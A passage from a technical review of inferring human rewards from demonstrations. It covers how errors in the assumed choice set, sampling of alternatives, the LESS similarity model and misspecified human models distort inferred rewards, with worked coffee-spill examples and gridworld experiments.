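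The correction cancels if π(D | j) is the same for every j in D, a condition McFadden calls uniform conditioning. Sampling the chosen dwelling plus one other at random satisfies this, because the probability of drawing a given pair is the same whichever of its two dwellings was chosen. Sampling the chosen dwelling plus one random dwelling from each of the other communities usually doesn't. Suppose one community has 1,000 dwellings and the only other has 10. If the household chose a dwelling in the large community, each dwelling in the small one is drawn with probability 1/10. If it chose one in the small community, each dwelling in the large one is drawn with probability 1/1,000. The correction therefore adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the value of the large community's dwelling relative to the small community's, because the former represents a hundred times as many dwellings.

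McFadden guarantees that the estimates approach the true preferences as the number of observed choices grows, but a robot may have only one demonstration. Suppose the learner pairs the 75% spill with one trajectory drawn at random from the other four, so that no correction is necessary. The posterior for "upright" is 0.78 if the draw is the 100% spill and 0.02 if it is the trajectory that spills nothing. Many demonstrations with fresh draws would average out this variation, but a learner with one demonstration and one small sample can't do that.

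The guarantee also depends on the exponential rule being correct. Guevara and Ben-Akiva note that large choice sets easily violate the rule's assumption that the unobserved parts of the options' values are independent. Neighboring homes, for instance, share advantages that the researcher hasn't measured.

### How sampling changes estimates of route choice

Routes resemble robot trajectories more than houses do, since a route is a sequence of moves through a network. Transport researchers usually generate a set of routes with an algorithm and estimate preferences as though travellers had chosen from that set. Prato (2012) observes that modellers select the algorithm and its settings by personal judgement. According to *Estimating route choice models from stochastically generated choice sets on large-scale networks*, the approach's main drawback is that its estimates depend on the algorithm.

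Frejinger and Bierlaire (2007), in *Random Sampling of Alternatives for Route Choice Modeling*, measured the effect on a small artificial network where they could list all 170 paths from start to finish. They simulated 3,000 choices by travellers who disliked length and speed bumps and preferred paths that overlapped little with others. They measured overlap with a "path size" attribute, which is 1 for a path that shares no links and smaller for one that shares many. A random walk biased towards the shortest path then drew ten paths for each choice. The corrected model adds log(kⱼ/q(j)) to the value of path j, where q(j) is the probability of drawing the path and kⱼ is the number of times it was drawn, plus one if the traveller chose it.

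| Weight on | True value | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.3 | −0.045 | −0.291 |
| Speed bumps | −0.1 | −0.404 | −0.077 |
| Path size | 1 | −0.203 | 1.03 |

Without the correction, the simulated travellers seem almost indifferent to length. The sampler favours short paths, so the chosen path doesn't look especially short next to the sampled alternatives, even though it is short compared with all 170 paths. The trade-off between length and speed bumps changes even more. A speed bump is as bad as a third of a unit of length under the true weights, but as bad as nine units under the uncorrected ones, so a route planner using the uncorrected weights would send people on long detours to avoid a bump.

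The correction was insufficient when the researchers computed path size from the sampled paths instead of all 170. The estimated weights were then 0.443 on path size and −0.326 on length. A sample of about nine paths is too small to show how many of the 170 use each part of the network. The correction also failed for the weight on length when the random walk was very strongly biased towards the shortest path. The coffee sampler had a similar problem, because it almost never drew the trajectories that mattered most.

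In this experiment the travellers did choose from all 170 paths, because the researchers programmed them to. Frejinger, Bierlaire and Ben-Akiva (2009), in *Sampling of alternatives for route choice modeling*, acknowledge that it is "behaviorally questionable" to assume that people choose from every possible path, but they assume it to avoid bias in the estimates. They also propose an "expanded" path size, which uses the sampling procedure to approximate the overlap in the full set, and report that it outperformed the original path size on artificial data.

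The same correction could make reward inference less accurate for a robot arm. It makes a sample of trajectories represent the full set, so if the arm's user cannot produce most of that set, an accurate correction restores trajectories that should be left out.

### The duplicates problem

Path size deals with a weakness in the exponential rule that remains even if the learner can list every trajectory. Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the two routes are equally good. The rule gives each a probability of 0.5. If the list also includes two routes almost identical to the original one on the right, there are four equally good options, and the probability of going left falls to 0.25. But someone who didn't mind which side they took has little reason to switch to the right just because it now has three slightly different paths. The economist Gérard Debreu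 pointed out this problem with duplicates in 1960. The same problem made the trajectory model predict the grip with nine continuations 90% of the time.

McFadden's answer was the nested logit model, which sorts similar options into groups. For a group whose members have similarity α, between 0 and 1, the model raises each exponentiated value to the power 1/(1 − α), then raises their sum to the power 1 − α. With four equally good routes, one on the left and three grouped on the right, the probability of going left is 1 / (1 + 3^(1−α)). It is 0.25 when α = 0, 0.37 when α = 0.5, and approaches 0.5 as α approaches 1. But the researcher has to define the groups in advance, which is difficult for a robot arm because its trajectories vary continuously.

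Duplicates also change what a learner infers from the same behaviour. In the coffee example, the learner that knows the choice set {75%, 100%} assigns "upright" a probability of 0.78 after seeing the 75% spill. Suppose its list contains three versions of the 75% trajectory that differ only by a slight wobble, and the user produced one of them. The extra copies take up some of the probability under both rewards, but more under "upright", where they are among the best options, so the posterior for "upright" falls to 0.66. If the list instead contains three versions of the 100% spill, the posterior rises to 0.86.

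### The LESS model

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose a rule that needs no predefined groups. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides the weight of each trajectory by that trajectory's total similarity to everything in the choice set:

P(ξ | θ, C) ∝ exp(β r_θ(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′), summed over every ξ′ in C

s(ξ, ξ′) = exp(−‖Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²)

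The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of features. Identical trajectories have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards zero as the features move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. Bobu and colleagues choose σ automatically, using the value that best describes how the sampled trajectories are spread out. If σ is so small that no two trajectories count as similar, or so large that they all count as identical, LESS gives the same predictions as the Boltzmann model.

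The total similarity measures how crowded the trajectory's part of feature space is. In the coffee example, each of three near-copies has a total similarity of about 3, so together they count as one trajectory and the posterior returns to 0.78. The demonstration's own similarity doesn't depend on θ and cancels in Bayes' rule, so LESS changes the inferred reward only by changing Z.

The division in LESS resembles the division by q in importance sampling but has a different purpose. Importance sampling corrects for how often the sampler draws each trajectory, without changing the model of the person. LESS assumes that the person chooses between kinds of outcome and that the number of ways to produce each outcome matters little. In practice the two corrections overlap, because when the sampler produces many trajectories of one kind, LESS divides by that crowding too, whether it came from the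 sampler or from the space of trajectories.

To test the claim about people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Some participants saw one good route on the left of an obstacle and one on the right. Others saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. Both groups also saw a bad route through the obstacle as the attention check. In the first group, 47.5% chose the left route. Given this starting preference, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group should choose left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% of the second group chose left.

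The Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from the data (p < 0.05) and the LESS prediction did not (p = 0.4). But the second group had only 37 people, so the gap between 41% and 47.5% amounts to two or three people, and a test this small couldn't rule out a moderate error in LESS. A nested logit with α of about three quarters would match the 41% exactly, but a model with a free parameter can always match one percentage. Participants also preferred one of the three right-hand routes to the other two, which neither model predicted. The result is good evidence that people don't count near-copies as fully separate options, but doesn't establish the exact form of the LESS rule. The participants also saw all their options on a screen, whereas a demonstrator has to think of them.

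### Learning too little or too much

According to Bobu and colleagues, a Boltzmann learner under-learns from demonstrations in dense regions of feature space and over-learns in sparse ones. In a dense region, many similar trajectories have high rewards whenever the demonstration does, so they increase Z and weaken the evidence. The learner becomes too confident in a sparse region because few trajectories are similar to the demonstration. Sparse regions are common for a robot arm, for example near its joint limits or in a narrow gap between obstacles.

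They examined this in a simulated grid with two objects that the demonstrator might want to stay close to or avoid. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, using eight rewards, and analysed every set with both models. On average, the learner gave the true reward a higher probability when it used the same model as the simulated demonstrator, whichever model that was. This confirms that the choice of model matters, but the case that LESS describes people still depends on the online experiment.

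Over-learning can produce the right answer by accident, as it did on one set of demonstrations where the Boltzmann learner did better than LESS. Most of the trajectories in that set stayed away from both objects and lay in a sparse region, while two passed closer to the bottom object, in a denser region. The Boltzmann learner gave those two little weight and inferred with high confidence that the demonstrator wanted to avoid both objects, which was correct. LESS gave them more weight and remained uncertain about the bottom object. If the two had been in the sparse region instead, the Boltzmann learner would have inferred the wrong reward with equal confidence.

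A weakness of LESS is that it relies on the learner's features to judge similarity. In another simulation, the demonstrator judged similarity partly by a trajectory's average position, a feature the learner didn't have. LESS still inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model. But Bobu and colleagues caution that if a missing feature made every option look distinct to the demonstrator, their choices would approach the Boltzmann pattern and LESS would be the wrong model.

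### A test on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a robot arm with seven joints to carry a coffee mug by moving the arm themselves. The three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from the person's own body. No one can compute the full Z for such an arm, so the learner summed over a sampled set of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 trajectories. The researchers drew ten different sets of each size and measured how much the ten posteriors disagreed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

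With one demonstration at a time, the results depended on the task:

| Task | Result for single demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Laptop | LESS steadier with 10, 30 and 100 trajectories; no significant difference with 300 or 1,000 |
| Table | LESS steadier overall |
| Own body | Significant difference only with 1,000 trajectories |

In an example from the table task, both models inferred the same most probable reward from two sets of 100 trajectories, but the Boltzmann learner's confidence varied more between the sets. This fits the account of density, because a small random set may contain many trajectories like the demonstration or hardly any, and the Boltzmann learner treats that chance difference as information about the person.

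When the researchers pooled the demonstrations of all 12 users, the result reversed, and LESS was less steady than the Boltzmann model. On the laptop task, the Boltzmann model did better with the smallest sets, but its advantage shrank as the sets grew. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few of the 12 demonstrations are likely to fall in a sparse region, where they dominate the Boltzmann posterior whichever set the learner draws.

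The experiment could measure the learners' consistency but not their accuracy, because nobody knew the users' exact rewards. A learner that gave the same wrong answer every time would have achieved a perfect score. The Boltzmann learner's consistency on the pooled data may have come from relying on the same few users each time. Bobu and colleagues say it remains unclear whether LESS was less accurate on the pooled data, or whether the Boltzmann model is preferable when there are many varied demonstrations.

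Neither model provides a way to tell whether a trajectory belongs in the choice set. The five trajectories in the coffee example are evenly spaced, so there are few duplicates for LESS to down-weight. If the learner's set includes the level-cup trajectory, which the user cannot manage, LESS will still favour "spill".

Zandonati and colleagues, whose system appeared five years after LESS, still use the plain exponential, averaging over the motions their planner proposes without discounting similar ones. If the planner tends to propose many versions of one motion, the learner assigns a higher probability to the demonstrator choosing that kind of motion. Duplicates are less of a problem for methods that take β to its limit, as Larian and colleagues do in most of their analysis, because a copy of a trajectory only repeats an inequality the learner already has.

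## How an error in the choice set changes the inferred reward

A learner that wrongly counts keeping the cup level among the user's options will infer that the user likes spilling coffee. The size of this error can be calculated exactly, because the choice set affects the likelihood only through the normalizing constant Z.

### The error in one demonstration

Suppose the demonstration ξ belongs to both the true choice set C_H and the assumed choice set C_R. The correct likelihood is exp(β r_θ(ξ)) / Z_θ(C_H), and the learner uses exp(β r_θ(ξ)) / Z_θ(C_R). The numerators are the same, so

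log P(ξ | θ, C_R) − log P(ξ | θ, C_H) = log Z_θ(C_H) − log Z_θ(C_R)

The demonstration doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so for a given candidate reward, the error is the same whichever trajectory the demonstrator shows, even if the demonstration is lucky or unusually careful.

If the learner overestimates, C_R contains everything in C_H and more. The ratio Z_θ(C_H) / Z_θ(C_R) is then a probability: the chance that someone with reward θ, free to choose from all of C_R, would land in C_H by choice. Writing this chance as P(C_H | θ, C_R) gives

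P(ξ | θ, C_R) = P(ξ | θ, C_H) × P(C_H | θ, C_R)

The first factor is the real evidence, and the second comes from treating the demonstrator's limits as a decision. In the coffee example, with β = 5, a fully capable person would spill 75% or more only 2.2% of the time if they wanted the cup upright, and 92% of the time if they wanted to spill. The learner therefore treats the user's inability to do better as evidence that multiplies the odds of "spill" by 42.5. This changes the true odds of 3.5 to 1 in favour of "upright" to about 12 to 1 against.

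When β is large, the best trajectory dominates each sum, and the error for a given reward is roughly −β times the gap between the best trajectory in C_R and the best in C_H. Under "upright" the gap is 0.75 of a cup, because the user can do no better than a 75% spill, while C_R includes a level cup. Under "spill" the gap is zero. A learner that overestimates the person's options therefore penalises each reward according to how much the person's limits lower their best achievable return under it, and drifts towards rewards under which the limits don't lower that return.

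Underestimating reverses the factor. The learner divides the correct likelihood by the probability that the demonstrator would have chosen from the smaller set C_R. If C_R contains only the demonstration, this division cancels the likelihood completely, every reward predicts the demonstration with certainty, and the posterior equals the prior. An assumed set can also include impossible trajectories while leaving out possible ones, in which case both factors apply. The four cases look like this after one demonstration of the 75% spill:

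| Assumed choice set | Z under "upright" | Z under "spill" | Posterior for "upright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 100% (the true set) | 0.0303 | 190.9 | 0.78 |
| All five trajectories | 1.399 | 207.6 | 0.076 |
| All except the 100% spill | 1.392 | 59.2 | 0.023 |
| The 75% spill alone | 0.0235 | 42.5 | 0.50 |

Leaving the 100% spill out of the choice set makes the inference worse than including every trajectory. A person who wanted to spill would have preferred only that trajectory to the one shown, so without it the demonstration looks like the best possible attempt at spilling.

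Because the two rewards are exact opposites and the trajectories are evenly spaced, the posterior depends on the assumed set only through its midpoint. The log odds for "upright" are 2β × (midpoint − spill shown). A 75% spill looks careful under the true set, whose midpoint is 87.5%, but deliberate under the set of all five trajectories, whose midpoint is 50%. Changing β affects the learner's confidence but not which reward it favours.

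### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

An error in the choice set does not change the inferred reward if it multiplies Z by the same factor under every candidate reward, because the factor cancels when the learner normalizes its posterior. Suppose the learner adds to the true set one trajectory that spills 87.5%. This raises Z by 42% under both "upright" and "spill", so the posterior stays at 0.78. Adding the trajectory that spills 50% instead multiplies Z by 3.7 under "upright" but by only 1.06 under "spill", which lowers the posterior to 0.50.

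The number of impossible trajectories in the choice set is a poor predictor of the error in the inferred reward. A motion that smashes the cup adds almost nothing to Z if every candidate reward rates it very low. The motion that keeps the cup level causes a large error by itself because one candidate reward rates it very highly and the other doesn't.

An error in the choice set may distort one inferred preference without affecting another. Suppose the learner is also inferring a weight on time, and the user can combine any available spill level with either a fast or a slow pass. Z is then the product of a sum over spill levels and a sum over times. Overestimating the user's steadiness changes only the first sum, so the inferred weight on time stays the same if the learner's priors on the two weights are independent. But if the user can hold the spill to 75% only by moving slowly, and the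 learner assumes they could have done so quickly, it will infer from the slow pass that the user prefers to move slowly.

If errors don't cancel, the error in the log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Three demonstrations of the 75% spill raise the posterior for "upright" to 0.98 if the learner assumes the true choice set, but lower it to 0.0006 if it assumes all five trajectories were available. Even if a learner that assumes all five starts out 99% sure of "upright", it is 89% sure after one demonstration, 40% after two and 5% after three.

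Varied demonstrations do not correct the error either. A noisy user will sometimes spill everything. A single 100% spill gives "upright" a posterior of 0.22 with the true set and 0.007 with all five trajectories, so the odds again differ by a factor of 42.5. On average (geometric mean), each new demonstration from this user doubles the odds of "upright" for the learner with the true set and divides them by about 21 for the learner with all five. More data therefore make the second learner nearly certain of the wrong reward, whereas ordinary sampling error would shrink.

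### Fitting a continuous weight

Two opposite rewards are a crude set of hypotheses, and one might hope that a learner free to choose any weight would find a compromise. Let the reward be −w times the spilled fraction s, and let k = βw, so that a positive k means the person dislikes spilling. For N demonstrations with an average spill of s̄, the log-likelihood is

L(k) = −N [k s̄ + log Σ exp(−k s′)], summed over the spills s′ in C_R

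Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives minus the average spill that the model predicts, so

dL/dk = N × (average spill predicted by the model at k − s̄)

The slope of the log-likelihood is zero at its peak, so the best-fitting weight makes the model's average feature value match the demonstrations' average. With several features, this holds for each one. The maximum-entropy argument starts from this same matching condition, which here follows from maximizing the likelihood.

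Four demonstrations of the 75% spill and one of the 100% spill average 80%. Matching this average, as in the maximum-entropy calculation, gives k ≈ +5.5 with the true set and k ≈ −2.9 with all five trajectories. The sign flips because a model with all five trajectories predicts an average spill of only 8% at k = 5.5. The learner has to lower k to raise the prediction to 80%, and the prediction is still too small at k = 0, so k must be negative. Adding only the 50% spill to the true set is enough to reverse the sign, giving k ≈ −1.2.

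With more data, the estimate would converge to the wrong value. If the user's true k is 5, their long-run average spill is 80.6%, and a learner that assumes all five trajectories were available converges to an estimate of about −3.0.

According to Jonnavittula and Losey, a robot that ignores a user's limits usually learns to match the user, spilling some coffee because the user did. The outcome is worse in this example because the fitted model matches the user's average only when it includes noise. A robot that chooses the best trajectory under the fitted reward, without the noise, will pour out the whole cup.

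### Estimates that grow without limit

The predicted average spill cannot match the observed average when the demonstrations lie at the edge of the assumed choice set. If the learner knows the true set and every demonstration is the 75% spill, the smallest available, the observed average is 75%. Any finite k leaves some probability on the 100% spill, so the predicted average is always higher. The likelihood of one demonstration is 0.78 at k = 5, 0.993 at k = 20 and 0.99995 at k = 40. It keeps rising towards 1 as k increases, so no best estimate of k exists.

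In this case the estimate at least diverges in the right direction. If the choice set instead contains every trajectory except the 100% spill, the demonstration is the largest spill in the set, and the estimate of k falls towards minus infinity. This is a small example of what Freedman and colleagues identify as the worst case for reward inference, where the demonstration is the least attractive option in C_R under the true reward. If the set contains only the demonstration, the likelihood is 1 at every k, so the demonstration provides no information about k.

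For several features, a finite estimate exists only if the average feature list lies strictly inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the feature lists in the assumed set. (If that shape is flat in some direction, the data provide no information about the weight in that direction.) The average is more likely to fall on the boundary when the choice set is small or there are few demonstrations.

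Fixing the length of the weight vector or adding a prior keeps the estimate finite but does not correct its direction. For example, under a bell-shaped prior on k with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the most probable k after one 75% spill is about +2.3 with the true set and −3.6 with the set that omits the 100% spill. An estimate's moderate size may therefore be due only to the prior.

### Other wrong models of the demonstrator

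A learner's model of a person can be wrong in several ways, including about the choice set. Researchers have studied such modeling errors in general, using simulations and proofs.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with systematic biases, such as overestimating their control over random events or caring only about the near future. They ran exact Bayesian inference in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards, and scored each learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives the true reward. Learners that treated the biased demonstrators as noisily rational scored worse than if they had ignored the demonstrations and kept their prior. Similarly, one demonstration raises the coffee learner's log loss from 0.69 under its prior to 2.58 when it assumes all five trajectories were in the choice set.

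One of their illustrations is close to a choice-set error. A short-sighted demonstrator in a small grid plans at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a second reward is more than four steps away. A noisily rational person would take this path only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one, so the learner concludes that the two rewards compare this way. It reaches this conclusion because it treats the distant reward as an option the demonstrator rejected, when the demonstrator never considered it.

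In many of the simulations, the learner needed only the right type of bias and could be wrong about its strength. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noisy rationality. When the learner knew exactly how far ahead the demonstrators planned, their short-sightedness could even help it infer their preferences. In a simulated motorway merge with four possible preferences about speed, drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, which revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Among drivers who planned three steps ahead, some swerved off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. Because all these demonstrators were simulated, the results can't establish how large the effect is for real people.

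Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model guarantees a nearly correct reward. They proved one result in each direction. The negative result applies when actions are continuous. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and whose most likely actions are the demonstrated ones, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the maximum possible. The proof constructs this demonstrator by raising the probability of tiny intervals around exactly the actions in the data, and only under the true reward. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a bias of this shape.

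Hong and colleagues' positive result limits the average squared error in the reward weights to 2/c times the error in the model of the demonstrator. The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's behaviour to the model's prediction, under the true reward and averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The result assumes that a single reward fits best and that the log-probability of every action curves downwards, by at least an amount c, as the weights change. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a weight rises must not become more likely again as the weight rises further. This condition fails in a simple grid they describe, where moving up is best when the goal's reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

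The coffee example meets these conditions if the learner restricts k to between −5 and 5 and treats the choice of trajectory as a single action. For an overestimated set, the divergence equals log Z_θ(C_R) − log Z_θ(C_H) at the true reward, which is the quantity from the start of this section with its sign reversed. With all five trajectories it is 3.83. The constant c is about 0.011, so the theorem gives an upper bound of roughly 700 on the squared error. The actual squared error is about 64, since k moves from +5 to −3, and no squared error on this range can exceed 100. The bound holds but rules out no value of k in the range, because adding the level cup is a large model error as measured by the divergence. If the assumed set omits anything the demonstrator might do, the divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound.

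In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the model of the demonstrator improved. This held for simulated biases in three grids and in Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a pad, and for a policy trained to imitate ten human players of the game. Each test involved inferring only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so one preference was less likely to be mistaken for another than it would be with many features.

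Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to this way of measuring the error. Weights of +0.001 and −0.001 are very close together but reward opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead measure the distance between two rewards by how they rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings agree, 1 if they are reversed and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They also assume the learner sees the demonstrator's complete policy, so no error comes from a shortage of data.

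By this standard, the noisily rational model tolerates almost no error. If the learner is wrong by any amount about the transition probabilities or about how steeply the demonstrator discounts later rewards, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. Suppose a cup slips from a robot's gripper 10% of the time, but the learner believes the rate is 11%. The learner can't tell the true reward from one that also adds 110 whenever the grip holds and subtracts 890 whenever it slips, because by its own figures these changes average out to zero. They actually add an average of 10 per grip, so a robot pursuing this reward would grip things for no purpose. Multiplying both changes by ten makes the error ten times larger, so even the smallest mistake about the slipping rate can matter.

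These are worst-case results over every possible reward function, including ones that assign enormous rewards to chance outcomes. A learner limited to two or three sensible features could not represent the reward in the gripper example. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays within the restricted class. The theorems on transition probabilities are still relevant to choice sets, because in the action-by-action form of the model those probabilities help determine which trajectories the demonstrator could have produced.

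*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) had already shown that a wrong β is harmless in the same framework. When the complete policy is observed, changing β only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so β is the least important parameter to tune here when demonstrations are hard to fit.

Kim and colleagues attribute errors in the inferred reward to the likelihood itself, which tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if they do it badly. Their method replaces the likelihood with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance in the environment. They construct data on which a maximum-entropy estimate stays wrong by a fixed amount, while the guarantee for their method becomes arbitrarily tight.

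This limit has the same problem with the coffee user. The 75% spill falls short by 0.75 of a cup under "upright" and by 0.25 under "spill". A declared limit between those values rules out "upright" and keeps "spill", and a limit of 0.75 or more keeps both. Since no value of the limit keeps only "upright", the method needs a second demonstrator. Someone who could hold the cup level would have no shortfall under "upright" and a shortfall of a whole cup under "spill", so any declared limit below one cup would rule out "spill".

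## Five kinds of choice set error compared by experiment

The shopper in the supermarket example noticed only the expensive packet of peanuts. Their true choice set had one member, so the purchase reveals nothing about their preferences. If an observer wrongly thinks the shopper considered both packets, how badly this misleads the observer depends on the preference the observer is trying to infer. If the shopper would have preferred the cheaper packet, the observer infers the opposite of the truth, but if the shopper does like flashy packaging, the observer reaches the right conclusion with more confidence than the purchase justifies.

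Freedman and colleagues, who first presented their work at a 2020 workshop on AI safety, classified choice set errors by how the demonstrator's actual choice set overlaps with the one the learner assumes, and by whether the best option was available to the demonstrator. They then simulated each kind of error and measured how much it harmed reward inference.

### The classes

Let ξ* be the trajectory with the highest true reward among all those in C_H or C_R. The letter in a class's name depends on where ξ* lies, and the digit depends on how the sets overlap:

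| | C_R is part of C_H | C_R contains C_H and more | The sets partly overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ* is in both sets | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| ξ* is only in C_R | impossible | B2 | B3 |

When the learner underestimates the demonstrator's choice set, every trajectory in the learner's set, C_R, is also in the demonstrator's. ξ* therefore can't be in C_R alone, so B1 cannot occur.

The table has no row for a ξ* that lies only in C_H. Freedman and colleagues omit this case because their simulated demonstrator always picks the best available trajectory. That demonstrator would show ξ*, and the learner could detect that ξ* is outside C_R and fall back on a safe default policy. For the same reason, they consider only pairs of sets in which the demonstration belongs to C_R. A noisy demonstrator might show a second-best trajectory that does belong to C_R, and the error would then go undetected. The five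 classes therefore cover every undetected error only if the demonstrator always picks the best trajectory.

The digit depends only on the choice sets, but the letter also depends on the true reward. A learner that assumes the coffee user could choose any of the five trajectories makes a B2 error if the user wants the cup upright, but an A2 error if the user wants to spill. If the user wants the cup upright and the learner leaves out the 100% spill, the error is B3 instead. A designer may know that the assumed set is probably too large, but can't tell A2 from B2 without knowing what the demonstrator wants.

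### The gridworld design

The experiments use four grids of 20 by 20 squares. Each square contains an amount of lava between 0 and 1, and the lower-right square is the goal. A trajectory starts in the upper-left corner, moves one square at a time in any of eight directions, and ends at the goal or after 35 steps. The shortest route takes 19 moves, which leaves room for detours. The reward is a weighted sum of the lava encountered, whether the trajectory reaches the goal, and the number of steps. The learner knows that the goal is worth 2.0 and starts with a uniform prior over the other two weights.

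For each grid, Freedman and colleagues collected every trajectory that is optimal under at least one candidate reward, and drew C_H and C_R at random from this master set. They generated six pairs per class in each grid, for a total of 24 per class. Drawing from the master set is a strong restriction because it excludes trajectories that are optimal under no candidate reward, which a clumsy person may produce. With the two rewards in the coffee example, only the 0% and 100% spills are ever optimal, so this procedure could not produce a user whose best effort is a 75% spill.

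In each case the demonstrator shows the best trajectory in C_H. The learner computes one posterior using C_H and another using C_R, and a planner finds the best behaviour for the average reward under each. The researchers then compare the two in two ways:

entropy change = entropy with C_H − entropy with C_R

regret = true reward earned after inference with C_H − true reward earned after inference with C_R

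A positive entropy change means the wrong set made the learner overconfident. Regret here is relative to the learner's performance with the true choice set, and that performance may itself be far from the best possible. Regret is negative when the wrong set happens to lead to better behaviour.

### Results

| Class | Entropy change | Mean regret | Standard deviation of regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
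| A1 | mean +0.256 | 0.04 | 0.49 | not reported |
| A2 | mean −0.256 | −0.04 | 0.49 | not reported |
| A3 | median above 0 | −0.001 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| B2 | median below 0 | 0.228 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| B3 | no clear direction | 2.059 | 6.38 | 24.73 |

Median regret was zero in every class because the wrong set typically changed the learner's beliefs too little to change the robot's behaviour. The averages come from the minority of cases in which the behaviour did change, and in B3 some of those cases produced very large regret. A regret of 24.7 is about twelve times the value of reaching the goal.

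The entropy result for A1 and A2 is the clearest. With a standard deviation of 0.23 over 24 cases, the mean of 0.256 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But it reflects a tendency of these random sets and does not follow from the definition of the class. An A1 learner whose set contains only the demonstration learns nothing and is underconfident. An A2 error can also cause overconfidence. Suppose an expert coffee carrier can spill 0% or 25% of the coffee, wants the cup upright and spills nothing. With β = 5, the true set gives "upright" a posterior of 0.78. Adding a 100% spill to the set raises the posterior to 0.99, because a person who wanted to spill would almost certainly have chosen that option.

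The regret figures are much less certain. The standard error is about 0.13 for B2 and 1.3 for B3, so both means are less than two standard errors above zero. The cases also share four grids, so they are not fully independent, and the real uncertainty is probably larger. One case accounts for half of B3's total regret, and without it the mean would be 1.07. At least one other case must have had regret above 8, given the reported standard deviation. The 24 cases show that B3 errors can be catastrophic, but they are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

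### How a B3 error reverses the reward

The better reason to worry about B3 is that it permits Freedman and colleagues' worst case, in which the demonstration is the worst trajectory in C_R under the true reward. They point out that this can't happen in the A classes, where the demonstration is the best trajectory in either set (unless others tie with it). In B2, C_R includes everything the demonstrator could have done, including the poorer trajectories they passed over, but in B3 those trajectories may be missing, and every other trajectory in C_R may be better than the demonstration.

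This is so damaging because the demonstration can be at least as likely under the opposite of the true weights as under the true weights, at every β. Suppose C_R contains n trajectories and the demonstration is the worst of them under the true weights θ. The exponential rule then gives it a probability of at most 1/n. Under the opposite weights, −θ, it is the best of the n, so its probability is at least 1/n. In the gridworlds the goal's weight is fixed, so −θ is not among the candidates. But if every trajectory in C_R reaches the goal, that weight cancels out of the probabilities, and the argument applies to the weights on lava and time.

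Freedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a demonstrator who dislikes both lava and long trajectories but has only two poor trajectories to choose from, and shows the one with slightly less lava. In the B2 version, C_R contains both trajectories and some shorter ones with equal amounts of lava. The learner correctly infers that the demonstrator dislikes lava, because C_R includes the trajectory with more lava, but the shorter alternatives lead it to infer that the demonstrator likes long trajectories. In the B3 version, the demonstration is the longest trajectory in C_R and has the most lava, so the learner wrongly infers that the demonstrator likes both lava and long trajectories.

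B2 is only relatively safe, because a demonstration can mislead without being the worst option in the set. The 75% spill is only the second-worst of the five trajectories under "upright", yet the learner still favours "spill". Under B2, the demonstration can even be the worst option in C_R, as in the peanuts example if the shopper would have preferred the cheap packet. Freedman and colleagues argue that B2 avoids this case, but their argument requires C_H to have more than one member. A shopper who notices only one packet has no rejected alternative to constrain the inference.

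### The demonstrator who stops at the goal

Freedman and colleagues built a fifth gridworld to model a specific human limitation, since the random sets don't represent one. In it, the demonstrator takes "goal" to mean the place to stop, and considers only trajectories that end there. The learner's set contains every trajectory that is optimal under some candidate reward, including one that avoids the lava entirely and never reaches the goal.

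The demonstrator never thinks of that trajectory and shows a long path that reaches the goal through some lava. Because the learner counts the lava-free trajectory as a rejected option, its posterior is wrong and underconfident. The entropy change is −0.614 and the regret is 0.666, a third of the value of reaching the goal.

Freedman and colleagues call this an outsized effect for a small mistake. The mistake concerns only one trajectory, but the regret is within the usual range for B2, the class this case belongs to if the lava-free trajectory was the best one. The example is more useful as evidence that such errors can arise without any physical limitation. The demonstrator could easily have stopped short of the goal, so a learner that modelled their abilities perfectly would still have made the mistake. The researchers constructed the case by assuming the bias, and did not measure how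 often people have it.

### When errors cancel on average

The regrets for A1 and A2 are equal and opposite, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Let R(C, ξ) be the true reward the robot earns if the learner sees the trajectory ξ, assumes the choice set C, and the robot then maximises the average reward under the posterior. Let ξ_X be the trajectory the demonstrator would pick from a set X. If X is the true set and Y the assumed one, then

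Regret(X, Y) = R(X, ξ_X) − R(Y, ξ_X)

If the two sets trade places, then

Regret(Y, X) = R(Y, ξ_Y) − R(X, ξ_Y)

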